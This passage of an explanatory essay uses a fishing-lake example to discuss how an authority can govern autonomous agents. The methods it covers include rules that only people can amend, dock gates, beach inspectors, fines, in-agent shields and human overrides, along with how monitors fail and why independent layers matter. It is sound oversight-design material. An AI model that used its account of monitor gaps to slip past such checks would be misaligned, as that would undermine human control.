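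With the default settings, the governance system in *AgentCity* takes in $51,000 a month and pays out $98,700, so people would have to adjust the fees or payments to keep it solvent. The paper reports no results from its main experiment, which was still running, so its claims about cooperation and cost remain predictions.

### Rules that are harder to amend

Separating powers does not stop a majority from voting for a bad rule. Ruan and Zhang deal with this by arranging rules in three tiers. Only people can change the foundational rules or the procedures for making rules, while the agents can write rules for particular tasks. Software rejects any new task rule that conflicts with the foundational ones.

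Ghoroghi's building has two tiers of temperature limits. The tenants' agent can raise the ordinary comfort limit from 26 °C to 27 °C for an event that pays compensation, as long as the log records the change. Changing the absolute ceiling of 28 °C requires advance notice, the consent of every class of party, and a person's approval. The ceiling protects occupants who take no part in the agents' bargaining.

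On the lake, an entrenched total limit of 40 tonnes would stop the four owners from agreeing to take 15 tonnes each, but they could still trade quotas among themselves under the ordinary rules.

But entrenchment also protects mistakes. If changing the 40-tonne limit requires everyone's consent, a single owner could block a correction after a survey finds that the lake can bear only 30. It would be better to entrench the principle that the total must not exceed the lake's capacity as measured by the latest independent survey. The number could then change after each survey, while the principle and the method for choosing the surveyors would remain hard to amend. This would give the surveyors a lot of power, so their data should be open to challenge.

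### Four questions for the lake

The authority can choose its methods by answering four questions in order. The order matters because the early answers rule out whole families of methods, while the later ones only affect how to use those that remain.

**Can the authority inspect and alter the agents?** It cannot, because the four boats belong to different owners. It may encourage owners to install governors or shields, which would help honest owners avoid accidental breaches, but it can't rely on these safeguards. It also can't control how the boats learn. Its remaining options are prevention from outside the boats and sanctions.

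**Can the authority see breaches?** Prevention can cover the dock, where the authority can weigh every landing. The beach needs monitoring, because the authority sees nothing there unless it sends an inspector or compares the landings with a survey of the fish.

No one can reverse a breach on this lake, because a fine does not bring back the fish. The authority should therefore block excess landings where it can, using a gate at the dock.

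**Are exceptions common?** The hospital needs 15 tonnes only occasionally, so the gate can apply the usual limit and switch to the shortage quotas in rounds that have a certificate.

An emergency without a certificate is harder to handle, because the other boats may already have landed 10 tonnes each. Letting the hospital's boat land 15 would then bring the total to 45 and harm the stock, whether or not the emergency is real. Suppose the authority values that harm at 40 credits and thinks one claim in five is true. Opening the gate is then worthwhile on average only if the extra fish would be worth more than 200 credits to the patients in a real emergency, since 0.2 × 200 = 40. If a phone call to the hospital raises the chance that the claim is true to 80%, the threshold falls to 50 credits. An official who can make that call is therefore more useful than a gate with no override.

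The complete arrangement has a gate at the dock, an official who can open it, and an inspector on the beach. If the inspector catches only 30% of breaches, like the weaker monitor in the earlier calculation, the fine must be at least 40 credits. Requiring each owner to deposit the same amount ensures that the authority can collect the fine.

### Changing one condition

If a single company supplied all four boats and let the authority inspect their software, rules inside the agents would become the first choice. The boats could share the hospital's stock level and adjust their quotas without a certificate. If the boats learned by trial and error, a shield could keep them within the limit from the first round. The authority would no longer need an inspector on the beach to deter cheating, though a gate at the dock would still catch programming errors.

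If the lake had a hundred landing places and nobody could watch them all, both the gate and the fine would lose most of their effect. The authority would do better to regulate something it can see, such as when boats are on the water. If a boat can catch at most 1 tonne an hour and a single lookout can see whether any boats are out, opening the lake for 10 hours a round would limit each boat to 10 tonnes wherever it lands. This rule is cruder, because the hospital's boat would need extra hours and an owner could exceed 10 tonnes by buying a faster boat.

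If boats kept their catch alive in tanks until the end of the round, the authority could order an owner to put the surplus back. It could then reverse a breach, so it would have much less reason to block one. The hospital's boat could take 15 tonnes, and its owner could argue the case before the round closed. The authority would need to fine only owners who hid fish or refused to return them.

If the hospital needed 15 tonnes in nine rounds out of ten, the authority should set the standard quotas at 15 tonnes for the hospital and 8⅓ for each of the others, and return to 10 each in the rare round when the hospital has enough. The official would still judge requests at the gate, but far fewer of them.

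### Why authorities combine methods

In most versions of the lake, no single method is enough, because each leaves a gap that another can fill more cheaply. An inspector on every boat would cost 16 credits a round. With a gate at the dock, one inspector on the beach is enough and costs 4, because the beach is the only other place to land fish. The gate also protects the stock from owners whom no fine would deter, and the official can correct it when it is too rigid.

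Combined methods protect the lake much better when they fail independently. If a gate misses 10% of attempted breaches and a separate inspection misses half of what gets past the gate, 5% go undetected. But if the gate, the inspector and every boat's governor all rely on the same make of faulty scales, all three will let through the same excessive catch. Before the authority pays for another layer of enforcement, it should check whether the new layer uses different instruments, software and people from the existing ones.
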